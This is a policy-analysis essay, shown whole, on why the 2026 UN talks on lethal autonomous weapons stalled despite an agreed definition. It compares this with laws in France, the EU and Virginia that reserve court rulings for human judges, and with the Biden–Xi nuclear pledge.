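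The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions to ban* (2018) blames the 2018 result on the consensus rule, which let a small group of countries hold back the majority. The 2021 failure is more revealing because the experts had reportedly made significant progress towards outlining a legal ban before Russia and others stopped their report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. So five years before the events of 2026, progress on the content of a ban had already failed to bring a treaty closer.

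The opponents have also stayed much the same. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) blamed that year's outcome mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. In September 2026 Lex International named the same four among the main opponents of negotiations, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Both lists come from campaigners, but if they are right, five years of work on the wording won over none of the four.

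However, a table of setbacks is bound to make procedure look more important than it was, because it includes meetings cancelled over unpaid dues but not meetings taken up by arguments about words. The group spent many of its meetings on such arguments.

### Which weapons?

*So just what is a killer robot* traces the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that selects and attacks targets by itself, to a 2012 directive of the US Defense Department. Britain used "autonomous" only for machines able to understand higher-level intent, and no such machine existed. In a 2018 paper, China proposed five conditions for an autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could teach itself new abilities. The Harpy, the flying bomb that hunts for radars, is autonomous under the American definition but not under the British or Chinese one.

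A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving anything up if it defines them as machines nobody has or would want. Much of the argument over definitions was therefore about which weapons to keep, so not all those years are evidence that the concept was too vague for a treaty.

Some of the difficulty was genuine, however. The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several observers worried when the chair restored the word "identify" from an earlier draft. A weapon now had to do all three things by itself to count as autonomous, so its owner could argue that a person had already identified the target by telling the weapon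 what to look for. To close this gap, the chair's team added that a weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, but the critics thought this was inadequate.

The same draft dropped a passage defining "lethal" and left the word undefined, although the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes that the talks are formally about lethal weapons only. It is understandable that delegates struggled with the word, because a Harpy is aimed at a radar but may kill the people operating it.

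Governments did not always need a definition to agree on rules. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of target such weapons may attack and how long and how widely they operate, and that nobody should deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group still left open what counted as an autonomous weapon.

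### How much human control?

*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named two key disagreements, over which weapons a treaty covers and over what a human must do when using one. Resolving the first doesn't resolve the second, and governments tried many wordings for the human's role.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36, later many governments | Control that makes a real difference, by a test nobody has settled |
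| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | The US directive | As much judgement as the armed forces consider appropriate |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The group's drafts of 2025 and early 2026 | Both, in an amount that varies with the situation |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | An American proposal of March 2026 | An honest effort |
| "Control and human judgment" | The text of September 2026 | Both, though only the judgement is expressly human |

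The American proposal came after the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that good faith and care were not enough. A commander who approved two hundred targets in an afternoon might well have acted in good faith.

The choice between "control" and "judgement" can change what a contract or law requires. Varella quotes the alleged wording of a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Because the Pentagon's directive refers to human judgement, a strict lawyer could argue that its policy never requires human control, in which case that part of the contract would restrict very little.

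This partly supports Russia's complaint that terms like "meaningful human control" have no clear definition in international law. No treaty defines that phrase, and governments read such phrases differently. But treaties often create new definitions, so the complaint is a reason to negotiate. Pakistan made a similar point in March 2026, arguing that delegations should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its words already appear in the laws of war. The word "feasible", which Russia has accepted in Additional Protocol I, is also hardly more exact.

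Russia had a separate objection that no shared definition of human control could resolve. A week after the group finished its work in September 2026, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that his country saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. He said human control was important, but states should decide for themselves what form it takes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records both statements.

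### The text of September 2026

In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let the group work out what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. Over the next three years the group held thirty days of formal meetings on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

The definition remained in dispute until the end. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists new suggestions from the chair on the defining paragraph, dated 31 August 2026, the day the final session opened. The chair circulated another draft of the whole report on 3 September, the day before the deadline. On the evening of Friday 4 September he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction in which a meeting runs past its deadline but officially still takes place on that date. The group then adopted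 the report by consensus, officially on Friday, though the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday.

Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained the definition, which he called a working characterization, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It depends on what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the definition by selling an autonomous weapon as something that usually has a human operator. Delegations had proposed definitions based on purpose or primary function, but the group had not adopted them.

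He also explained what happens when a human chooses the targets in general terms, as with weapons like the Harpy. If a commander approves a class of targets, such as "all hostile radars in this valley", and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the weapon is still autonomous. It apparently is not autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as one column of tanks, and let the weapon divide up the targets within it.

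Reasonable people could draw that line elsewhere, but the definition is clear enough to classify actual weapons and attacks. That would be surprising if governments were simply unable to say where autonomy begins.

Delegations had more trouble with the human part. In his later summary, In den Bosch said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. But "context-appropriate human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment", which no longer applies "human" to "control", a combination the United States had refused in March. Dropping "context-appropriate" might make the requirement stricter, since the term had given governments an excuse for less control in some situations. How much the new phrase weakens the text depends on whether control by a machine would satisfy the requirement.

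Turkey joined the consensus but first put on record a reading of the text under which it took on no new obligations. Its delegate said the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey read each "must" in the text as restating a duty that states already had. The delegate added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding agreement.

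Austria, which wanted a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations. It complained that important paragraphs had been removed, without listing them, and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text three years in the making. Acheson reports that observers had already complained in January that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

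At least one change seems to have strengthened the draft. Observers had also complained in January that it only recommended legal reviews of new weapons, but by September the paragraph on those reviews contained a "must", judging from the list in Turkey's statement. The governments and campaigners who disliked the final text still thought it was usable. Austria called it a solid basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered it a sufficient foundation for starting them. Austria and Human Rights Watch both wanted negotiations, so they had a reason to be generous, but they would have found it hard to build a treaty on a text without substance.

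Russia also welcomed the report and hoped the November conference would endorse it. In the same speech, it said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Austria warned that another round of discussion would not solve anything.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the conference in Geneva opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. The dispute was over the rights of observers, not the definition of a weapon, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

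Two plans for a binding treaty were then circulating. One, which a clear majority supported early in the week, would have finished negotiations by 2028. The other, preferred by about a dozen states, set a deadline of one year. Løvold followed the drafting, much of which took place behind closed doors, and describes how the first plan shrank.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol, which is a treaty attached to the CCW |
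| Thursday evening | To "negotiate", or perhaps to "consider and formulate", a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anybody seemed to understand |
| Friday night | To negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol; then simply an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
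| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2 a.m. the majority had already given up its main demand, a binding agreement, by accepting the word "instrument", which can mean something non-binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone an hour and a half later. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Governments now have until 2028 to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

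The delegates' dispute over the phrases in the table was about whether to negotiate, what legal form the result would have, and whether it would forbid anything, not about what an autonomous weapon is or what a human must do. Earlier in the week they had also argued over the result's purpose, and the draft at that point would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. They were disagreeing about whether the world needs more law, which governments can do even if they all define the weapon in the same way.

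Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is particularly hard to explain as a worry about undefined terms. Russia has belonged for decades to the CCW, whose full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", so it presumably understands both terms.

The verb "elaborate" is less clear-cut. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later, so the verb is not as weak as it sounds. But that mandate specified that the result would be a convention. The Geneva mandate does not, so Russia or the United States can still prevent the result from becoming one. This ambiguity may be why people who followed the talks disagreed so much about the outcome.

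### What the veto did

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. A year earlier, only 42 states had said they were ready, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By the middle of the November conference, 98 states favoured a binding agreement, so supporters could probably have started negotiations under majority voting. The negotiators would then have dealt with the objections to the text.

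Deciding by consensus also makes it harder to tell who is blocking what. Once Russia had refused to "negotiate", no other government that disliked the idea needed to object. The United States had opposed a specific mandate for negotiations, but the events of the last night don't show whether it would have vetoed one on its own.

The same rule has stopped agreements about weapons that are easier to define. The CCW's parties spent years on anti-vehicle mines, which raise no comparable question about who decides to kill, and gave up in 2006 without a protocol. The convention last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have had poor prospects in this forum even if everyone had agreed on the boundary.

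The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it offers a partial comparison. Its First Committee backed resolutions on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in 2023, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Support was almost the same in 2023, before the expert group started its draft, as it was after the group agreed on a definition, so uncertainty about the boundary evidently did not stop governments from voting yes.

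The votes are a weak test, though. The resolutions did not oblige anyone to give up a weapon, and a government can support talks about autonomous weapons without knowing exactly what counts as one. The three resolutions also contained different requests, so small changes in the vote totals mean little.

The American vote is more informative. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and against the one in 2025. The expert group had been making the terms clearer between those votes, so growing worry about unclear terms is unlikely to explain the change. A better explanation is American hostility to UN action on AI in general, which was plain in other votes in autumn 2025.

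### Obstacle, pretext or empty agreement?

In September the group adopted a definition that every party could accept, but in November Russia refused to negotiate. This suggests that disagreement over the boundary was not the main obstacle, because an agreed definition should have made negotiations much easier to start. A year earlier, Liu had warned that negotiations might not begin before the end of 2026 even if the group reached consensus.

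Fear of a loosely worded boundary is reasonable and probably accounts for some governments' caution, but it doesn't easily explain why Russia refused to begin negotiations. A loose phrase that is harmless in a report can be dangerous in a treaty, where an enemy might use it to accuse a country's soldiers of a crime. Russia could therefore have tolerated "control and human judgment" in September and sincerely feared it as the basis for law. But a government with that fear should want to improve the wording, and it could do so in negotiations. Russia could also have vetoed the finished treaty if the wording was still too loose.

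Calling the disagreement over the boundary a pretext would be an overstatement. A pretext hides the real reason, and Russia openly told the preparatory meeting that it wanted no new restrictions. The United States has preferred "judgment" to "control" since its 2012 directive, long before anyone was close to a treaty, so it seems to hold that view sincerely, whatever else it wants. The complaint about unclear terms can be honest and still not decide the outcome. It is also an easy way to delay a text, because under the consensus rule any disagreement is enough.

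The third possibility, that governments reached agreement in September by taking the substance out of the text, fits best. The definition of the weapon became more exact, but governments removed most of what might have followed from it, which made it easier to agree on. The report did not prejudge the nature of any agreement, the definition left governments free to take a different view later, and Turkey at least read every "must" as a duty it already had.

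A commitment to reserve decisions for humans has to specify which decision a human must make, which is a separate question from which weapons count as autonomous. The September text settled the second question fairly well, but the first much less. "Control and human judgment" could refer to approving each target or to switching the weapon on, so a government that prefers one reading can accept the phrase without giving up its view. Anyone who tries to turn the text into law may still face this problem, although it wasn't what prevented an attempt.

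Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) suggested before the conference that framing the debate as a choice between a ban and failure might hide how much states agreed on, or how many different considerations divided them. Both suggestions were partly right. Governments agreed on more of the content than the outcome suggests, but they disagreed on whether to make law at all.

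Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would better test whether disagreement over the boundary is the obstacle, because Russia and the United States would have no veto. Løvold thinks that governments serious about the problem must now do this, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions once did. If the hundred or so governments that want a treaty still spent years arguing over what a human must do, disagreement over the boundary would be the cause of the delay.

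The events of November cannot show how much disagreement over the boundary contributed to Moscow's decision. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, no wording about human control could have changed the result that night, but we still don't know why Moscow sent its diplomats to Geneva without those instructions.

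## Where does a judge's ruling begin, and has it been reserved for judges?

Several national legislatures have passed laws reserving court rulings for human judges. Diplomats in Geneva, who needed Moscow's consent, could not do the same for weapons decisions. The hypothesis seems at first to explain these laws easily, because a signed and dated ruling is, on paper, about as discrete as a launch order.

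A judge signs the ruling, but clerks, probation officers, lawyers and, increasingly, software do much of the work that goes into it. If legislatures have managed to reserve that work for judges as well as the signature, that is evidence against the agreement claim, which implies that such laws should be hard to pass. So the test depends on exactly what the legislatures reserved.

### Two rulings, step by step

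Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary in an American county whose courts use a risk score. Courts that use such scores follow roughly these steps.

| Step | What happens | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A clerk collects the man's convictions and missed hearings | Matching records to the right person |
| Score | A formula turns the records into a 4 on a scale of 6 | It calculates the score |
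| Recommendation | The county's table turns a 4 and a burglary charge into "release with supervision" | It applies the table |
| Report | An officer interviews the man and adds comments | Summarising the interview |
| Hearing | The prosecutor asks for detention, the defence for release | Transcribing |
| Order | The judge releases him, sets conditions or detains him | Drafting the order |

Suppose also that the man missed one of those hearings because he was in hospital. Without that missed hearing, he would have scored 3, and the recommendation in the table would have been release without supervision. The judge has a few minutes for the case and sees a score of 4. The judge will learn of the mistake only if the defence lawyer knows about the hospital stay and mentions it.

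The table matters as much as the formula. Years earlier, a county official decided that a score of 4 means supervision and a 5 means detention. That official never meets a defendant, but lowering the detention threshold by one point would change the recommendation for everyone who scores a 4. Specialists have the same kind of influence when they set how closely a radar signal must match before a Harpy attacks.

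In a civil case, a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill, and the homeowner replies that the new roof leaks.

| Step | Where software can enter |
|---|---|
| The court assigns the case to a judge | Matching cases to judges by subject and workload |
| The judge reads the file | Extracting dates and facts, summarising the arguments |
| The judge researches the law | Finding earlier cases, or suggesting which of them apply |
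| The court hears witnesses | Transcribing |
| The judge decides who wins | Proposing a result |
| The judge writes the reasons | Drafting them |
| The judge signs | Nowhere, unless the law lets a machine issue rulings |

A draft judgment can influence a judge more than a score does, because a judge can explain in a sentence or two why they disagree with a score but may need an afternoon to replace a draft. Writing the reasons is also a check on the decision, because judges sometimes discover as they write that the reasons don't support the result. If software writes the reasons first, the judge has to notice the mismatch by reading, which is harder when the prose is fluent.

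By the properties used for the other domains, the two rulings look like this.

| Decision | One act? | One person? | One moment? | Rare? | Separable from inputs? | Separable from execution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge releases or detains a defendant | Yes, an order | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, since the judge hears both sides | Yes |
| A judge gives a civil judgment | Yes, a signed judgment | Yes, or a small panel | Yes | No | Yes, if the judge reads the file; hardly, if software summarised it and wrote the draft | Yes |

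Apart from rarity, these ratings are close to those for a president's order. Both decisions also have the same weakness, which is that they depend on information that someone or something else prepared. But a judge usually has more time than a president, and two opposing lawyers who are paid to point out the software's mistakes.

### Do judges follow the machine?

Research on risk scores suggests that judges don't simply obey them. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compares bail decisions in Kentucky before and after 2011, when the state made a risk score a mandatory part of them. Bail practice changed markedly at first, but judges drifted back to their old habits, and releases rose only slightly. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports a similar pattern in felony sentencing in Virginia. The scores did influence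 judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

On this evidence, judges still largely make their own decisions when they are given a risk score. That doesn't always help defendants, since a judge may ignore a score out of prejudice as well as wisdom. The findings also come from simple statistical tools that produce a number or a category, so they are weak evidence of how judges would respond to software that gives them several pages of argument.

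Evidence on drafting tools is much thinner, and most of it concerns what courts want or plan. France is a useful case because its law on the subject is so old. The Sénat reported in December 2024 that lawyers and other regulated legal professions were already adopting generative AI, while judges and court staff lagged after years of underinvestment in their computers. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’IA au service de la justice* proposed giving all judges and ministry staff a secure AI assistant from 2025 for research, summaries, drafting and transcription.

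The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has used AI to remove names from published decisions since 2019. Since 2020, another tool has helped direct appeal briefs to the right civil chamber. The court has also experimented with software that finds similar decisions and summarises them. In 2025, a working group at the court listed what its staff needed from AI. The list included help with drafting but not with deciding, according to Vie-publique.fr's *IA et justice* (2025).

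That distinction may be hard to maintain. In the builder's case, software that drafts the reasons has to assume that one side wins. A judge could avoid the problem by choosing the result first and then asking for a draft that supports it, but the technology doesn't require this order.

### The French rule of 1978

In 1976 the French government proposed that no court or administrative decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based *solely* on automated data processing. Parliament then changed the text. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the successive versions.

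The act of 1978 has two sentences where the draft had one. For administrative and private decisions, it forbids using an automated profile of someone's personality as the sole basis. For court decisions, it omits the word "sole" and so forbids using such a profile as a basis at all. Djeffal concludes that the act outlawed even decision support for the judiciary. On that reading, a court in France that used our burglar's score as one reason among several would probably break the law, even though the judge heard both sides and signed the order.

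The French rule is thus broader than a reserved signature, and it covers a specific upstream input. According to the agreement claim, this kind of law should be difficult to pass.

Part of the explanation is that the law took very little away from French courts. Parliament was reacting to a scandal over SAFARI, a plan to link the government's files on every citizen. Its members had also read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", as Djeffal translates a Senate report of 1977. But French judges had no such tool, and neither did anyone else in France, so in the earlier model the gain from breaking the promise was close to zero.

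The French legislature nonetheless kept the distinction between court decisions and other decisions when it rewrote the data protection act in 2018 to fit new EU law. Under Article 47, in the edition annotated by the data protection officers' association AFCDP, a court decision assessing someone's behaviour still may not be based on any automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Other decisions with legal effects are forbidden only if they are based solely on automated processing, and there are exceptions. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018) put the same sentence about courts into a separate article of the bill, in the part on criminal justice data.

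The distinction is easy to miss, even for specialists. AFCDP's marginal note on Article 47 appears to summarise it as a ban on courts or anyone else making decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

The rule covers only rulings that assess behaviour and software that evaluates personality, so it probably wouldn't apply to the builder's case, in which the software summarises invoices and drafts a paragraph about a roof. An AI assistant doing this work could determine much of a judgment without evaluating anyone's personality.

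### How "solely" spread across Europe

The French rule became the model for European law, though in its weaker form. The European Commission's first proposal for a data protection directive, in 1990, gave people a right not to be subject to an "administrative or private decision" whose sole basis was an automated profile. This closely follows the second sentence of the French rule, but the proposal had no counterpart to the first sentence, which was about courts.

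The final directive of 1995 covered courts again because it applied to any decision with legal effects, but only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Every EU member state had to adopt such a rule. Governments outside the Union wrote their own, and Djeffal's collection includes laws from Senegal, Uruguay and Russia. Russia has had its rule on automated decisions since 2006, as part of its data protection law, although it considers "human control" too undefined for a treaty on weapons.

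The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and kept the word "solely" in its Article 22. The article allows fully automated decisions in several cases, including when a government authorises them by law with suitable safeguards or when the person affected agrees. It therefore doesn't reserve court rulings for judges absolutely. Criminal cases fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.

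The drafters knew about the weakness of "solely". In the early 1990s the Commission warned that a computer's result seems so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and give up responsibility. In 2014 the European Parliament tried to address this by proposing that certain decisions based on profiling should not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and that a human should assess the case and explain the result. The final regulation says only "solely". The negotiators may have had other reasons for the change, but lawmakers did consider wording that would have covered more of the automated steps that come before a human decision, and they ended up with the narrower wording.

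### When a score is already the decision

A word like "solely" leaves room for two excuses. A company that produces scores can say that its customers make the decisions, and the customers can say that a human looked at the score. The EU's top court, the CJEU, dealt with the first excuse in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. If that was right, nobody owed her an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because the agency hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

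The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would let companies get around Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection.

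The court answered the boundary problem by asking which step settles the outcome in practice, not which step is the decision by nature, and it was prepared to find that step before the human's signature. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding about how the banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and an ordinary piece of information when another does.

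"Almost all cases" measures only how often people agree with the machine. A test with planted errors would reveal more, but courts rarely have such evidence. A bank might then be tempted to overrule the score in a few harmless cases each month and record doing so.

Under the same reasoning, whether the county's risk score counts as the decision would depend on how the judges used it. The score would look like the decision if they detained nearly everyone the table marked for detention, but not if they behaved as Stevenson found judges did in Kentucky. This is only an analogy, because the county is American and the GDPR does not cover European criminal courts. The question could arise directly in a European civil court, where the answer is uncertain. De Cooman notes that legal scholars have debated, in light of the ruling, what "decision" means in a process with several stages and how much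 human control stops a decision from being "solely" automated.

A later judgment, of 27 February 2025, deals with a related issue, what people must be told about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. Under the judgment, people in that position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and a bare formula is not enough. Rödl's *France* discusses what this means for companies. The judgment makes a decision easier to contest once somebody has identified it, but it doesn't change the point at which a decision begins.

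### The AI Act classifies tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to explicitly reserving rulings for judges in recital 61, which states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals, the explanatory text before a law's articles, help courts interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves. The binding articles instead classify software by its purpose.

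AI systems intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, are "high-risk". They are allowed, but their makers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, set out its view of where the category begins and ends. The guidelines are a consultation draft and would not bind anyone, but they show in unusual detail how a regulator would divide up a judge's work.

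| Tool for a court | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |
| Assigns cases by specialisation and workload | Not high-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword | Not high-risk |
| Extracts facts and groups similar cases, and does nothing else | Could be exempt as preparatory |
| Selects the key arguments from a transcript | May be high-risk |
| Reads the facts and suggests which precedents apply | High-risk |
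| Drafts a judgment, even for a small or undisputed debt | High-risk |

The Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without influencing those decisions unless a human reviews them, or only does preparatory work. All four exemptions are meant for tools that don't materially influence the outcome. According to the European Commission, a tool that recommends a result in a particular case is not preparatory, however many people look at the recommendation afterwards. A system that profiles people can't use any of the exemptions, so a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend would stay in the high-risk category.

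Two features of the draft address the eviction office's trick of automating one small step at a time. If several modules work together, a regulator should assess them as one system, even if each would be exempt alone. A maker also cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a human to the process. The draft treats the presence of a human as one requirement among several, with no effect on whether the rules apply, whereas most promises about human control rely on it to make the arrangement acceptable.

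The rules have gaps, though. Makers decide whether their own tools are exempt. Software that lawyers use falls outside the high-risk category because lawyers don't act on the court's behalf, so whole paragraphs of a judgment could come from an AI-written brief without anyone using a high-risk tool. The rules also don't apply to courts yet. They were due in August 2026, but Addleshaw Goddard explains that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include tools for judges.

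The AI Act shows that lawmakers can write detailed rules for a decision with many steps without first agreeing on which step is the decision. This weakens the agreement claim less than it might seem to, because the Act regulates the earlier steps but leaves courts free to automate them. Only the final decision is meant to stay with a human, and that provision appears in a recital.

### What Virginia left out

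American courts have usually treated risk scores as advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let a sentencing judge consider a score that was not the determining factor. Virginia went further and passed a statute, but its legislators narrowed the reservation as they changed the text several times in three months.

The first version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), dealt mainly with what happens before the ruling. It required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it even to inform a decision about pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. It also required a record of what the tool had recommended and why the person had accepted, modified or rejected it.

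| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Introduced, 13 January 2025 | Human review of the output before use, with written reasons |
| Passed by the House | The output may inform the decision but not be its sole basis |
| Senate committee's text, 12 February | The responsible official decides, and not solely on the basis of the output |
| Enacted, 2 April | The responsible official decides, and not without "the involvement of a human decision-maker" |

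The House version, summarised in VPAP's *HB1642* (2025), had already dropped the written reasons. The Senate committee's text, printed by the Virginia General Assembly, still contained the word "solely". The bill that both chambers sent to the governor apparently did too, because the radio station WMRA (2025) reported in March that it would prevent decisions based solely on AI. The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), does not contain the word. Legislators probably removed it in the session that produced this text, when they consider changes that the governor has asked for.

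The difference could matter in court. Suppose a magistrate approves every recommendation without reading the file. A defence lawyer could argue with some force that these decisions rest solely on the tool, but would find it much harder to argue that no human was involved. The act also requires the magistrate to make the decision, so the lawyer could still argue that the magistrate hadn't really "made" it. The act also leaves any use of a tool's prediction open to legal challenge.

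The first version of the bill named four kinds of decision. The enacted version also covers prosecution, adjudication, correctional supervision and rehabilitation, and it still did in June 2026, according to the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025). Legislators were evidently willing to reserve more kinds of decision for humans, but they removed the part that told officials how to handle the machine's advice in reaching each decision.

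That part would also have helped show whether the promise was being kept. A researcher could have used the record of recommendations and reasons for following them to look for officials who always agreed and always gave the same reason. Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the state senate, told the station he was worried about officials basing decisions on predictions rather than on what a person had done. The statute still allows this if a human official makes the decision.

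### Mostly the last step

The table shows what each law would do in the hard cases. The entries simplify, and no court has tested most of them.

| Law | A machine issues the ruling | A judge relies on a risk score | A judge signs a machine's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| French act, Article 47 | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden if the score evaluates personality and is a basis for assessing behaviour | Usually allowed |
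| GDPR, Article 22 (not criminal cases) | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed, unless the score in effect decides | Allowed if the judge's review is real |
| AI Act | Contrary to a recital | Allowed, with duties for a high-risk system | Allowed, with duties for a high-risk system |
| Virginia (criminal cases) | Forbidden | Allowed, but open to challenge | Allowed, but open to challenge |

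Reservations for judges clearly didn't stall, but most became law by covering only the final act, or only the extreme case in which no human contributes anything, as the agreement claim predicts. It also fits the claim that lawmakers in Brussels and in Richmond each had a text that covered earlier steps and passed a narrower one. But these are only two cases, and the record doesn't show that lawmakers in either place chose the narrower text because a boundary was hard to draw.

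The French rule fits the hypothesis less well, because it bars one kind of input from the courtroom altogether. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat "no personality profiles" as a conspicuous line of the same type as "no gas". Parliament named something judges may not use, without trying to say where a ruling begins. If that reading is right, lawmakers can protect a gradual decision by forbidding a recognisable input, and only the input has to be identifiable.

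That works only while the input is recognisable. Article 47 applies to processing "intended" to evaluate someone's personality, which describes a risk score well but a general assistant much less well. If a judge asks such an assistant to summarise a defendant's file, and the summary calls him unreliable and quick to anger, the software has done roughly what the legislators of 1978 feared, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

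## Do the parties' interests explain the same outcomes better?

When the French parliament barred personality profiles from the courtroom in 1978, no French judge was using them. A sceptic could explain this and every other successful commitment by the parties' interests. On this view, governments promise to leave a decision to humans when they don't want to automate it and refuse when they do, so it matters little whether the decision is a single act. This explanation is the main rival to the hypothesis, and it is simpler.

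### What the parties would have given up

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. A leader who let a machine order a launch would give away the greatest power of the office and accept some risk that faulty software starts a war. This would save a few minutes, which matter only if an attack might destroy every weapon the country could retaliate with. On this account, Biden and Xi each gave up an option he didn't want and received the same assurance from a rival whose mistakes could kill millions.

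Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said something close to this in Lima. He told reporters that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*. Xi also doesn't seem to have received anything in return. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi attacked American export controls on advanced technology in his opening remarks, yet Biden's team kept urging the incoming administration to keep them. If China got nothing in return, it probably gave up little by agreeing.

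Sullivan's remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, though. If China had been about to automate its missiles, an official announcing an agreement would hardly tell the press. Sullivan also called human control over the decision a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, but that fits the agreement claim just as well, since a promise about one act is easy to state. China also did not make the promise when first asked. According to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the two countries had never made such a statement before, and American officials had earlier complained that China was refusing to.

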